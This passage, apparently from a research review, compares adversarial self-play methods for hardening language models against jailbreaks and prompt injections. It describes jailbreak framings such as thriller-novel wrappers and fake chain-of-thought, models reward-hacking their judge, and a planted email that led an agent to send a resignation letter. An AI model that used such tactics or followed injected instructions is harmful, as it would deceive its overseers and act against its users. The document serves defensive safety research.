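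Switching between the models after every step instead of every ten gave no improvement. The attack success rate rose from 21.8% to 22.9% on WildJailbreak and from 22.9% to 28.2% on DAN. These differences are within the variation between runs, but they give no reason to switch as often as possible.

### Attacks that stay narrow

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers settled on a few framings, most often a request for help with a thriller or crime novel, even though joint training is meant to keep attacks varied. They suspect this lack of variety is why their defender stayed weak against DAN's persona prompts.

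The curriculum may be part of the cause. It trains the attacker against a frozen defender, which tends to narrow an attacker's tactics, so AdvGRPO's attacker probably starts joint training strong but with a limited range of tactics.

The researchers tried two fixes based on token entropy, which measures how unpredictable the attacker's next word or word fragment is. One adds a reward for entropy in the first five tokens of an attack whenever average entropy falls too low. It was hard to tune: a maximum strength of 0.1 kept entropy at a moderate level, while 0.15 made the attacks incoherent. The other, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), rescales the updates so that those raising entropy balance those lowering it. After 200 steps of training, the attackers compared as follows:

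| Measure | No fix | Entropy reward | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Overlap in wording (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Difference in meaning (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The entropy reward made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten points. OPEFO had little effect. The researchers read the attacks and found that even the more varied ones mostly placed the harmful request in a fictional or professional setting.

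Token entropy is a poor measure of strategic variety. An attacker with one strategy and 1,000 equally likely wordings has an entropy of $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ over complete prompts, while an attacker with ten equally likely strategies and one wording for each has an entropy of $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. Raising entropy can therefore add paraphrases without adding any new strategies. These experiments also used a frozen GPT-4.1 as the defender, so they did not test the fixes against a defender that learns to resist the thriller framing.

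Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies directly, giving the attacker several sets of instructions, or training against several defenders. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, use related ideas. Their attacker receives examples of nine ways to wrap a request, and its reward depends on how well its attacks work against several families of models. They also penalise attacks that resemble earlier successful ones in wording or meaning. For a similarity of $x$, the penalty is

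$$e^{kx}-1,\qquad k=\ln(11/6),$$

before weighting. That is about 0.35 for a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 for a similarity of 1, so close copies cost disproportionately more. Even a measure of meaning can miss a repeated strategy, though. Two thriller plots about different crimes may look quite different to it, although the same patch might stop both.

### Learning to exploit the judge

Both models learn from the judge's scores, so either can gain by exploiting the judge's mistakes. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' multi-turn training, the attacker often began answering the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt to draw out the answer. The researchers now give a prompt a quality score of zero if it contains signs of this, such as code blocks or numbered lists. They also give the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, which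 stops it from evading the judge by switching languages.

Such rules only block tricks that somebody has anticipated, and the scoring formula can create an incentive of its own. AdvGRPO scores an attack as

$$\frac{a(c+d)}{200},$$

where $a$ measures how closely the defender's answer matches the harmful request, $c$ how harmful the answer is, and $d$ how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. A detailed, relevant but completely harmless answer scores $10(0+10)/200=0.5$, half the maximum. An attacker can therefore earn a good reward by drawing out a long story with little dangerous content. This may have helped make fictional framings attractive.

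Liu and colleagues tested whether Self-RedTeam's gains came only from quirks in WildGuard, the classifier used as its judge. They trained another Qwen2.5-7B model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and scored both models with WildGuard. On WildGuardTest's attacks, the attack success rate was 15.6% after training with Qwen3Guard and 17.9% after training with WildGuard. If the gains came from exploiting WildGuard, the model trained without it should have done worse. The models also improved when other judges scored new attacks. This is good evidence against a simple exploit, although different judges can make the same errors.

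Tan and colleagues go further and train the judge as a third role. TriPlay-RL updates the attacker, the defender and the judge in turn. The judge learns from recent attacks and answers, which several other models label by majority vote. It sorts each answer into one of three categories:

- An unsafe answer earns the defender −1.
- A plain refusal earns 0.
- A safe answer with useful guidance earns 1.

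This scoring also reduces the incentive to refuse everything. If the defender can respond to a harmful request with safe guidance, it scores higher by doing so than by refusing.

A majority vote removes only mistakes that the voters do not share. If three models are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still right only 90% of the time, and the new judge will probably learn those errors too.

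Over ten iterations, the ASR against Tan and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, two public benchmarks for safety. The judge's accuracy also rose, and a matching run with a frozen judge would show how much of the defender's improvement came from training the judge. The long training phases may also matter. Each attacker iteration lasted 200 steps, and if the defender's phases were equally long, the refresh interval was closer to an iterated cycle's than to Self-RedTeam's.

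### Losing old defences during self-play

A short refresh interval keeps the attacks current but doesn't bring back old ones. Once the attacker stops using a tactic, the defender no longer trains against it, and later updates can weaken that defence without anyone noticing. The plain prompts in Self-RedTeam's training give the defender continued training on direct requests but not on earlier attack styles.

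*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) adds replay of past failures to self-play. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning needs only the stored prompt for replay, because the current defender writes new answers and the judge scores them. It makes sense to replay prompts more often if they still cause failures, and to check the rest occasionally.

Storing failures can also concentrate the judge's mistakes. Suppose 2% of the defender's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the safe answers. Out of 10,000 answers, the store would receive 180 real failures and 196 false ones. Replaying them would train the defender to avoid acceptable answers about as often as harmful ones. Having a second judge check each failure before it is stored would remove many of these errors.

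### Warning signs

A flat reward curve can mean that the models are near an equilibrium, that the attacker has run out of ideas or that conflicting updates have stalled both roles. The following signs help to tell these cases apart:

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Almost every attack fails from the first steps | The attacker is too weak and needs training of its own first |
| The defender beats its own attacker but often fails against outside attacks | The defender has overfitted to one attacker |
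| The attack success rate and the share of harmless requests answered fall together | The defender is drifting towards refusing everything |
| The attack success rate nears 100% while the share of harmless requests answered nears zero | The model is probably producing nonsense |
| Most attacks use the same framing, even though their wording varies | The attacker's strategies have collapsed |
| Rewritten prompts no longer match the intent of their seeds | The attacker is exploiting the labels |
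| Safety improves according to the training judge but not according to another judge | The models are exploiting the judge |
| Saved attacks from earlier in the run start working again | The defender is losing old defences |

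## Testing on new attacks, and what the direct comparisons found

A defender that resists every attack in its training run may have learned to resist only those attacks. Developers therefore need to test it on attacks from outside the training, and to know how much those attacks differ from the training ones. The tests below are ordered by that difference, from prompts much like the training ones to attacks by people trying to break the finished model.

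### A ladder of tests

| Test | Where the attacks come from | What a low success rate shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts of a trained kind | The same attacker or dataset, with new seeds | The defender learned more than the exact training prompts | Every other kind of attack |
| Held-out attack family | A method with no examples in the training | Some protection carries over | Other families, and versions adjusted to this defender |
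| Stored attacks made for other models | A public collection | Known attacks no longer work as they stand | Attacks adjusted to this defender |
| Adaptive attacks | A search or an attacker model aimed at the finished defender | Those methods fail within the budget they had | Other methods and larger budgets |
| Human red-teamers | People free to invent their own approach | These people failed, or needed a long time | People with other skills or more time |

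Developers can make a test on a familiar kind of attack harder by keeping the strongest examples out of training. Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. A good score means that GPT-5.6 can resist stronger attacks than it trained on, though they all come from GPT-Red.

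Holding out an attack family takes more care when a model writes the attacks. With a stored dataset, the developer removes the family before training. A trained attacker may rediscover the family during the run, so the developer has to sort the training attacks by tactic afterwards to check whether it did. Liu and colleagues sorted their attacks into 35 tactics to measure variety, and the same sorting would work for this check.

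Developers can also hold out the setting of an attack. For GPT-5.6, Wallace and colleagues held out one dataset from each type of task, such as web search, and held out agentic coding altogether. This tests whether robustness carries over to new tasks, rather than to new styles of attack.

Stored attacks take little compute to run, and every research group can use the same ones. The HarmBench collection that Liu and colleagues use has 1,500 attacks, 100 from each of 15 methods, and most of those methods targeted older open models such as Llama 2 and Vicuna. Nobody adapted the attacks to the model under test, which makes a large difference. Paulus and colleagues found that HarmBench's stored attacks succeeded 31.6% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, while GCG, the token-swapping search, succeeded 61.6% of the time when they ran it directly on the model. After AdvGame training, the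 rates were 4.7% and 25.3%, so GCG succeeded more than five times as often as the stored attacks.

Human-written attacks from an earlier competition also count as stored attacks if developers only replay them, because their writers never saw the new defender.

A failed adaptive attack shows only that one method did not succeed within one budget, so a developer should run several methods that work in different ways and count the model as having failed on a request if any of them succeeds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

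Human red-teamers can change the scenario as well as the wording. GPT-Red outperformed people on scenarios from a 2025 competition, but Wallace and colleagues caution that this does not make it better in general, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not try. Human testing is expensive and hard to repeat exactly. Its results are easier to interpret if they include how long each successful attack took, as in the study of the story-writing filter.

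### What to report with a success rate

Attack success rates should be reported with the number of attempts allowed. The rates from these tests are not directly comparable because that number differed. Liu and colleagues gave X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several harmless-looking questions, ten plans per goal, each running for three turns. Paulus and colleagues gave their own attacker ten prompts per goal, while a stored attack gets one attempt.

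Developers learn more from plotting an attacker's successes against its effort than from a single success rate. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent and counted successes as each attacker used more tokens. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. In a test with a small token budget, the agent would have looked about equally safe against both.

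The second figure to report is over-refusal, preferably measured on two kinds of harmless prompt, because one kind can miss most of it. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained with AdvGame's GRPO variant, WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time and DAN's persona prompts 0.3%. But the model answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8% before training. Compliance on XSTest fell much less, from 84.4% to 80.8%, because the model had learned to refuse a style of prompt, and XSTest mainly tests whether models refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

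The judge should also be independent of the training. Paulus and colleagues trained a version of AdvGame whose judge scored each answer separately, and its rewards on validation prompts looked better than those of the standard version. In the final tests, GPT-4o, which had no part in the training, judged that 30.8% of WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded against the version with separate scoring and 8.5% against the standard one. A developer who relied on the rewards would have chosen the worse model, because the rewards came from different judges and weren't comparable.

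Even independent judges can disagree enough to change a conclusion. Three papers have tested Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B, with these success rates before and after training:

| Tested by | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | 69.6% → 41.1% | 36.3% → 36.3% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | 89.7% → 72.6% | 61.3% → 42.3% |

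Training reduced the success of DAN prompts by almost half in one paper and left it unchanged in another. The two papers used different judges, and may also have used different prompt formats or saved models. Comparing two methods within one paper is therefore safer than comparing figures from different papers.

### Joint training against fixed prompts and a fixed attacker

Liu et al. and Paulus et al. both ran controls relevant to the training schedule. Each pair of figures in the next table gives the control first and joint training second. "Extra fine-tuning" means fine-tuning on the harmless examples that Self-RedTeam can add to preserve ordinary conversation.

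| Method and model | Control | WildJailbreak attacks (ASR) | HarmBench stored attacks (ASR) | DAN (ASR) | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed prompts | 51.4% → 27.2% | 8.3% → 4.6% | 12.2% → 4.0% | 98.3% → 95.5% |
| With extra fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-14B | Fixed prompts | 50.5% → 37.2% | 8.4% → 6.4% | 10.4% → 10.6% | 98.8% → 96.9% |
| With extra fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed prompts | 56.6% → 48.9% | 15.9% → 16.1% | 21.4% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
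| With extra fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B | Fixed prompts | 65.5% → 53.9% | 19.3% → 17.8% | 32.8% → 33.0% | 98.5% → 96.6% |
| With extra fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed prompts | 25.9% → 21.4% | 13.7% → 14.4% | 23.0% → 23.9% | 94.1% → 93.6% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed attacker | 16.6% → 8.5% | 5.1% → 4.7% | 15.0% → 10.3% | Not listed |

The top row has the largest gains, but few developers would want to release either of its models because both became worse at answering ordinary instructions. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to such instructions with GPT-4o's, the 14B model's win rate fell from 36.9% to 22.5% with fixed prompts and to 21.0% with self-play. The extra fine-tuning raised it to 35.5% and 38.1%, respectively, so the models in the rows with fine-tuning are closer to what a developer would release.

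In those rows, self-play showed its clearest benefit on WildJailbreak, the dataset that supplied the training seeds. It helped every model there, by 4.5 to 13.3 percentage points, but helped none of them against DAN. On HarmBench's stored attacks, the results range from 2.0 points better to 0.7 points worse. Each of those rates has a standard error of 0.6 to 1.0 points from the sample of 1,500 attacks alone, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

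Liu and colleagues report an overall 17.33% improvement in safety over the control for the 14B model with fine-tuning. Averaging the relative changes over all eleven safety and compliance tests gives almost the same number, 17.25%. More than half of that average comes from a single test of plain harmful requests, which counts as a 100% improvement because the rate of harmful answers fell from an already low 0.3% in the control to zero.

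Defender-Only may also be a weaker control than Liu and colleagues describe. They say it trains against static attacks, but according to their account of the data, only the runs with an active attacker rewrote any seeds. Defender-Only therefore seems to have trained on plain requests. If so, self-play differed from it both by including rewritten attacks and by renewing them.

Much of the gain could come from including rewritten attacks. In the WildJailbreak experiments, adding stored attacks and harmless lookalikes to the plain requests cut the attack success rate on the same test from 57.5% to 1.7%, even though the attacks were never renewed.

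Differences in training time are a smaller concern. Self-play alone took almost 50% longer than the control, but with the extra fine-tuning, self-play took 3 hours 32 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B and the control took 3 hours 35 minutes. That row is therefore close to an equal-time comparison of joint training with a single pass over plain prompts.

To separate the effect of new wording from that of an adapting attacker, AdvGame included a control with a fixed attacker. This attacker learned to write its prompts in the required format but not to make them more effective, and it kept rewriting seed prompts throughout the run. The defenders in both runs therefore trained on new wording at every step, but only one faced an attacker that adapted to it. Compared with the control, training the attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, cut it by about a third on DAN, and barely changed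 it on HarmBench's stored attacks.

This is the better evidence that an adapting attacker helps, though the fixed attacker was weak because it had not been trained to jailbreak. An attacker trained against the original model and then frozen would better represent sequential training. Paulus and colleagues also used a sample of WildJailbreak's attacks for validation, so the dataset with the largest gain was not fully held out. Their comparison has no error bars. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran one version of their joint training three times and found a standard deviation of 16.9 points on WildJailbreak. If AdvGame varied that much, a gap of eight points could easily be chance.

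Other parts of AdvGame mattered more than the attacker's training. Freezing the attacker's skill raised the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks by eight points. Scoring answers separately instead of comparing them raised it by 22 points, and generating training examples with the current models instead of their moving averages raised it by 41.

The GRPO variant suggests how much the game itself contributes. It keeps AdvGame's two separate models and non-zero-sum rewards but learns from scores, which makes it the version closest to Self-RedTeam. On Qwen2.5-7B, its success rates can be set between those of the other two methods:

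| Test | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame with GRPO | Standard AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench stored attacks | 16.8% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 41.1% | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 31.7% | 10.3% |

Separate models and different rewards seem to account for more than half of AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam on WildJailbreak. They seem to explain little of its lead on the other two tests, where most of the improvement comes with the switch to learning from comparisons and averaged models. This breakdown is rough because the two methods also differ in their judges and amount of computation.

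### Adaptive attacks on the finished models

Liu and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks on their finished Qwen models. They compared the results with the original models, not with Defender-Only, so these tests measure the effect of the whole method and cannot separate out the effect of the schedule.

| Attack | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 29.7% → 14.8% | 30.5% → 18.5% | 21.8% → 10.8% |
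| AutoDAN | 51.8% → 45.2% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 17.0% → 10.5% |
| X-Teaming | 88% → 62% | 88% → 80% | 76% → 66% |

Self-RedTeam training cut PAIR's success rate by up to half. The success rate of AutoDAN, which generates readable prompts by combining and altering the most effective ones, fell less on the smallest model. X-Teaming still succeeded against the trained models on 62% to 80% of goals. The test had only 50 goals, so the improvement on the 7B model amounts to four goals. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts, so its defender isn't trained to detect a harmful plan that unfolds over several turns.

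Paulus and colleagues tested both joint methods against the same adaptive attacks. TAP is the branching version of PAIR. The last column shows results against the attacker trained in AdvGame, with ten attempts per request.

| Starting model | Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
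| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

AdvGame resists PAIR and TAP much better than Self-RedTeam does, and both attacks use readable prompts that resemble the ones AdvGame trained on. The lead disappears against GCG, which uses strings of odd tokens. Self-RedTeam did better against GCG on Qwen and worse on Llama, by a handful of requests each time. AdvGame leaves such strings to filters, and without a filter about a quarter of requests still get through.

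Of the three defenders, only AdvGame's was trained against AdvGame's attacker, so the column for that attacker favours AdvGame. Even so, on Qwen the attacker succeeded against AdvGame's defender slightly more often than PAIR or TAP did.

DAN's stored persona prompts are another exception to AdvGame's lead. On Llama, these prompts succeeded 49.3% of the time against the original model, 42.0% against AdvGame and 32.3% against Self-RedTeam. WildJailbreak's attacks succeeded only 6.4% of the time against the same AdvGame model, so a developer who tested only on WildJailbreak would have missed a serious weakness.

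AdvGame used far more computation per run and a larger judge than Self-RedTeam. The Llama baseline may also be weaker than it should be. Paulus and colleagues trained it themselves with the public code, and it answered 72.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts and won 13.1% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. Liu and colleagues report 93.6% and 21.4% for their own version. Different judges may explain part of the gap on harmless prompts, but the lower win rate suggests that the two models were not equally good.

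AdvGame's robustness on Llama also came with many more refusals:

| Starting model | Harmless prompts | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildJailbreak | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | XSTest | 84.4% | 75.6% | 88.0% |

After AdvGame training, Llama refused 30% of the harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, although it had become slightly more willing to answer XSTest's requests. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because Llama, as the attacker, was worse than Qwen at writing harmless prompts that look suspicious, so the defender had too few chances to learn to answer them. The similar gap between Llama and Qwen under Self-RedTeam fits this explanation. A developer could add ready-made prompts of this kind to the training.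 Paulus and colleagues left them out to study the game alone.

### OpenAI's controlled experiment

Wallace and colleagues compared three kinds of attacker on direct prompt injections. The defender was a small model from the GPT-5 series. It trained against one of the following:

- a frozen model that wrote attacks from instructions alone;
- a frozen model that could also test its attacks on a defender and revise them;
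- a model that trained together with the defender.

The defender that faced the co-trained attacker improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust. Wallace and colleagues published the result as curves, which show the ranking but not exact success rates to compare with the other studies'.

The attacker with test queries is a useful control. If it queried the defender being trained, as in self-play, it could adapt each attack to the defender's current weaknesses without changing its own weights. Both runs would then have used up-to-date attacks, so the co-trained attacker's advantage would have come from what it had learned. In that case, a developer might gain more from letting the attacker build up skill over the run than from running a new search at every step.

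The choice of tests may favour self-play. For GPT-5.6, the direct prompt-injection tests were five categories of attack written by GPT-Red and one outside benchmark. If the experiment used a similar set, most of its tests resembled attacks that a co-trained attacker would find. Neither frozen attacker had any red-team training, unlike the attacker in a normal red-teaming cycle, so the comparison has the same gap as AdvGame's control.

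### The missing comparison

The controls in these three studies use fixed prompts or an attacker that never trains to attack. None is a well-run cycle of several rounds with the same amount of computation as joint training. *Adversarial Preference Learning* and *MixAT* also found that renewing the attacks beat leaving them fixed, but both renewed them every few updates, so they didn't test such a cycle either. Bullwinkel and colleagues varied the length of the turns, but only among short ones, and found no benefit from switching after every step instead of every ten.

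The closest comparison with a longer cycle comes from tests that Paulus and colleagues ran on public models. These include the defender from the two-round cycle in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, by Wang and colleagues, and RR, the hardened Llama 3 8B model that this cycle attacked. AdvGame started from the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | RR | After Wang and colleagues' two rounds | AdvGame |
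|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench stored attacks (ASR) | 7.3% | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak attacks (ASR) | 6.9% | 0.1% | 6.4% |
| WildGuardTest attacks (ASR) | 11.9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| DAN (ASR) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 42.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 48.4% | 11.2% | 69.9% |
| Harmless XSTest requests answered | 82.4% | 59.2% | 88.0% |
| Arena-Hard score for ordinary tasks | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.0 |

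The cycle produced the lowest attack success rates, but its defender refused almost nine in ten of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. Part of this over-refusal predates the cycle, since RR already refused more than half. The two methods also differ in training data, rewards, update method and amount of computation, so the table is weak evidence about how long a round should be. The refusal rates are a reason to compare schedules only at similar levels of over-refusal.

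A fair experiment would keep everything the same except the order of the updates. Suppose that the attacker and the defender each get 1,000 updates:

| Schedule | Order of updates | Refresh interval |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass training | 1,000 for the attacker, then 1,000 for the defender | 1,000 |
| Iterated cycle | Five rounds, each with 200 for the attacker and 200 for the defender | 200 |
| Short cycle | 50 rounds, each with 20 for the attacker and 20 for the defender | 20 |
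| Joint training | One for each, 1,000 times | 1 |

All four schedules would use the same starting models, seeds, judge, loss and share of harmless prompts. The longer cycles should also replay old attacks, because without replay they could do worse due to a problem that developers know how to fix. If replay also helps joint training, every schedule should use it.

Two schedules with the same number of updates can use different amounts of compute. Joint training can update both models from one exchange between them, whereas a cycle has to generate separate exchanges for its two phases. The researchers should record the processor-hours and, if one schedule uses fewer, extend its training to make up the difference.

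Before comparing robustness, researchers should adjust each defender until it answers the same share of harmless prompts, such as 95% of those in WildJailbreak. In Self-RedTeam, changing the balance between the harm and refusal rewards would do this. The main results should come from a held-out attack family and several adaptive attacks with a fixed number of attempts, because testing against the training attacker would favour whichever defender had seen it most.

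Each schedule would need repeated runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each schedule has $r$ runs, the standard error of the difference between two schedules is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}.$$

With a standard deviation of $\sigma=5$ percentage points and three runs per schedule, the standard error of the difference between two schedules is about 4 points, just small enough to detect a difference of 8 points. With the standard deviation of 16.9 points that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in their least stable setup, each schedule would need about 34 runs for the same precision. Stabilising the training first would take less compute.

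Running each of the four schedules three times, for twelve runs in total, would take roughly 100 to 200 processor-hours at Self-RedTeam's scale, plus the compute for the adaptive attacks. At AdvGame's scale, it would take up to about 9,200 processor-hours.

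## How AI developers combine the methods

A company can combine several training schedules when it trains a commercial model. OpenAI, which has published the fullest account, trains an attacker and defenders jointly, then uses the finished attacker to write training prompts for a production model. It repeats the process with stronger attackers for later models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also train their models to resist adversarial prompts, and published results allow a partial comparison.

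### Joint training inside a cycle of releases

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red by self-play against OpenAI's earlier models, then added its attacks to the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. They had used weaker precursors of GPT-Red in the same way for each production model since GPT-5.2 (OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-5.3 as the first). The attacker therefore trained with a short refresh interval, while the production models were trained against a new attacker only about once per release.

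GPT-Red had finished training before it wrote attacks for GPT-5.6, so its weights did not change in response to GPT-5.6. It could still adapt individual attacks by testing drafts on a defender, but Wallace and colleagues do not say whether they updated the attack prompts as GPT-5.6 improved. If they did not, GPT-5.6's training was close to a single pass over an unusually strong set of attacks.

OpenAI expects each more robust model to give the next attacker better practice. This works only while some attacks succeed, and GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of several versions of the model, just 0.05% of the time. If an attacker learned by comparing eight independent attempts at a task, only

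$$1-(1-0.0005)^8\approx 0.4\%$$

of those groups would contain a success. For indirect injections, TechRepublic gives an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol in OpenAI's August 2026 figures, so about 26% of groups would contain one. The next attacker has much more to learn from indirect attacks, unless its developers find harder direct tasks or reward it for near misses.

### How GPT-5.6 performed

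OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on attacks ranging from stored human prompts to new ones written for the model. In the table, all the results are converted to attack success rates.

| Attacks | Attack success rate on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and agentic coding tasks | 11% to just under 50%, depending on the set |
| New GPT-Red attacks in the scenarios of the 2025 competition | Below 4% |
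| Stored human attacks from that competition | 0% |
| Stored "fake chain-of-thought" attacks | 4.1% |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections overall | 0.05% |

The first row covers the hardest tests, which used the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, as well as the datasets and coding tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these sets. Some of the failures may be grading errors, since ambiguous tasks and wrong labels can stop any model from reaching 100%.

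Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 became more robust on the held-out attack sets during training, even though it never trained on those attacks. A rise during one training run is better evidence than a comparison between two releases, because the starting model is the same. But GPT-5.6 was learning many other tasks in that run, and some of them may have helped.

The success rate for human attacks was 0% after a person checked the one apparent success and found a grading mistake. This result is less impressive than it looks because the stored human attacks were a fairly easy test. In OpenAI's copy of the competition, human attacks had worked in only 13% of scenarios even against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 84% for GPT-Red.

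Fake chain-of-thought attacks show the cycle's effect most clearly. They imitate the defending model's private reasoning so that it treats an outsider's instruction as its own earlier thought. An early version of GPT-Red discovered the method, which succeeded 94.8% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI then trained later models on attacks from GPT-Red and its precursors, and the rate fell to 4.1%. This is good evidence that developers can fix a weakness once their attacker has found it. It is little evidence about weaknesses that no attacker has found, because the test attacks came from an attacker trained to specialise in this method.

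GPT-Red generated much of the training data and most of the tests, so the results probably overstate GPT-5.6's robustness. In the AdvPrompter experiment, a defender that had looked robust became vulnerable again once the same attacker had trained against it. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during the competition test but had not trained against it. Resuming GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as a target would show how well the "below 4%" result holds up.

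Comparisons between releases also don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Its controlled experiment with frozen and co-trained attackers used a smaller defender. Training two copies of a nearly finished production model, one with the attacks and one without, would measure the effect more directly and take much less compute than two full training runs.

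OpenAI also says that the extra robustness left normal capabilities unaffected and did not come from refusing legitimate requests. It gave no refusal rates with this claim, so outsiders cannot compare any effect on refusals with that of Self-RedTeam or AdvGame.

### Where the improvement is smaller

Recent models block known attacks so reliably that tests using them barely distinguish one model from another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a perfect score for the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol on stored injections aimed at connectors, which link a model to services such as email. GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 99.8%. A developer who used only this test would see almost no difference between models that perform differently against GPT-Red.

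OpenAI also tested the August models with jailbreaks that adapt over several turns of conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna performed about as well as their recent predecessors. This fits GPT-Red's training, which covered jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks less than prompt injections. The comparison is rough, though, because OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings, and it calls the jailbreak results directional because it is still changing the test.

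### Patches between releases

OpenAI has also used a faster cycle for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker. Like GPT-Red, this attacker could test and revise its drafts, using a simulator that showed it the agent's full reasoning and actions. OpenAI does not show that reasoning to outside users, so its attacker gets better feedback than a criminal would. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

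OpenAI continuously trains new versions of the Atlas agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that still work. In December 2025 it sent all Atlas users a newly trained model after the attacker found a new class of prompt injection. The timing of updates thus depends on what the attacker finds, and OpenAI can address a serious weakness before the next major model. It also uses successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. OpenAI published no attack success rates for Atlas before and after the update, so the benefit of the faster cycle is unknown.

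### Continuous testing at Google DeepMind

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of search methods as attackers against past, current and future versions of Gemini. The team tested Gemini 2.0, then used the findings to fine-tune Gemini 2.5 against such attacks. The attacks could adapt at any time, but the fine-tuning took place between model versions.

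The search looks for a single hidden instruction that works in many different conversations. Let $z$ be the instruction, $u$ the user's request and $d$ the private data in the conversation, and let $A$ equal 1 if the agent sends that data to the attacker and 0 otherwise. The attacker tries to reach the left-hand side of

$$\max_z\,\mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[A(z,u,d)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{u,d}\Big[\max_z A(z,u,d)\Big].$$

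The right-hand side allows a different attack for every conversation, as the min-max objective for image classifiers does. Suppose half of users ask for email summaries and half ask for calendar help. One attack instruction always works on the first group and never on the second, and another does the reverse. Either instruction alone succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker who could choose between them for each user would succeed every time.

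Shi and colleagues concentrate on the single instruction because an outsider cannot see the private data in advance, and because an attack that takes little effort and works on many users at once could do the most damage. They search for the instruction using invented conversations and private data, then test the result on examples not used in the search. Even if the instruction rarely succeeds in this test, the agent may still be vulnerable to an attack written for one particular person.

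Many defences that did well on Google's fixed test set failed after small changes to the attacks. Adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without a noticeable loss on other tasks, but Shi and colleagues do not consider it enough alone, since nobody can list every possible attack. They also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. In a small example of the same pattern, OpenAI's August figures show that indirect injections succeeded 2.94% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna and 3.77% against the larger Sol, according to TechRepublic.

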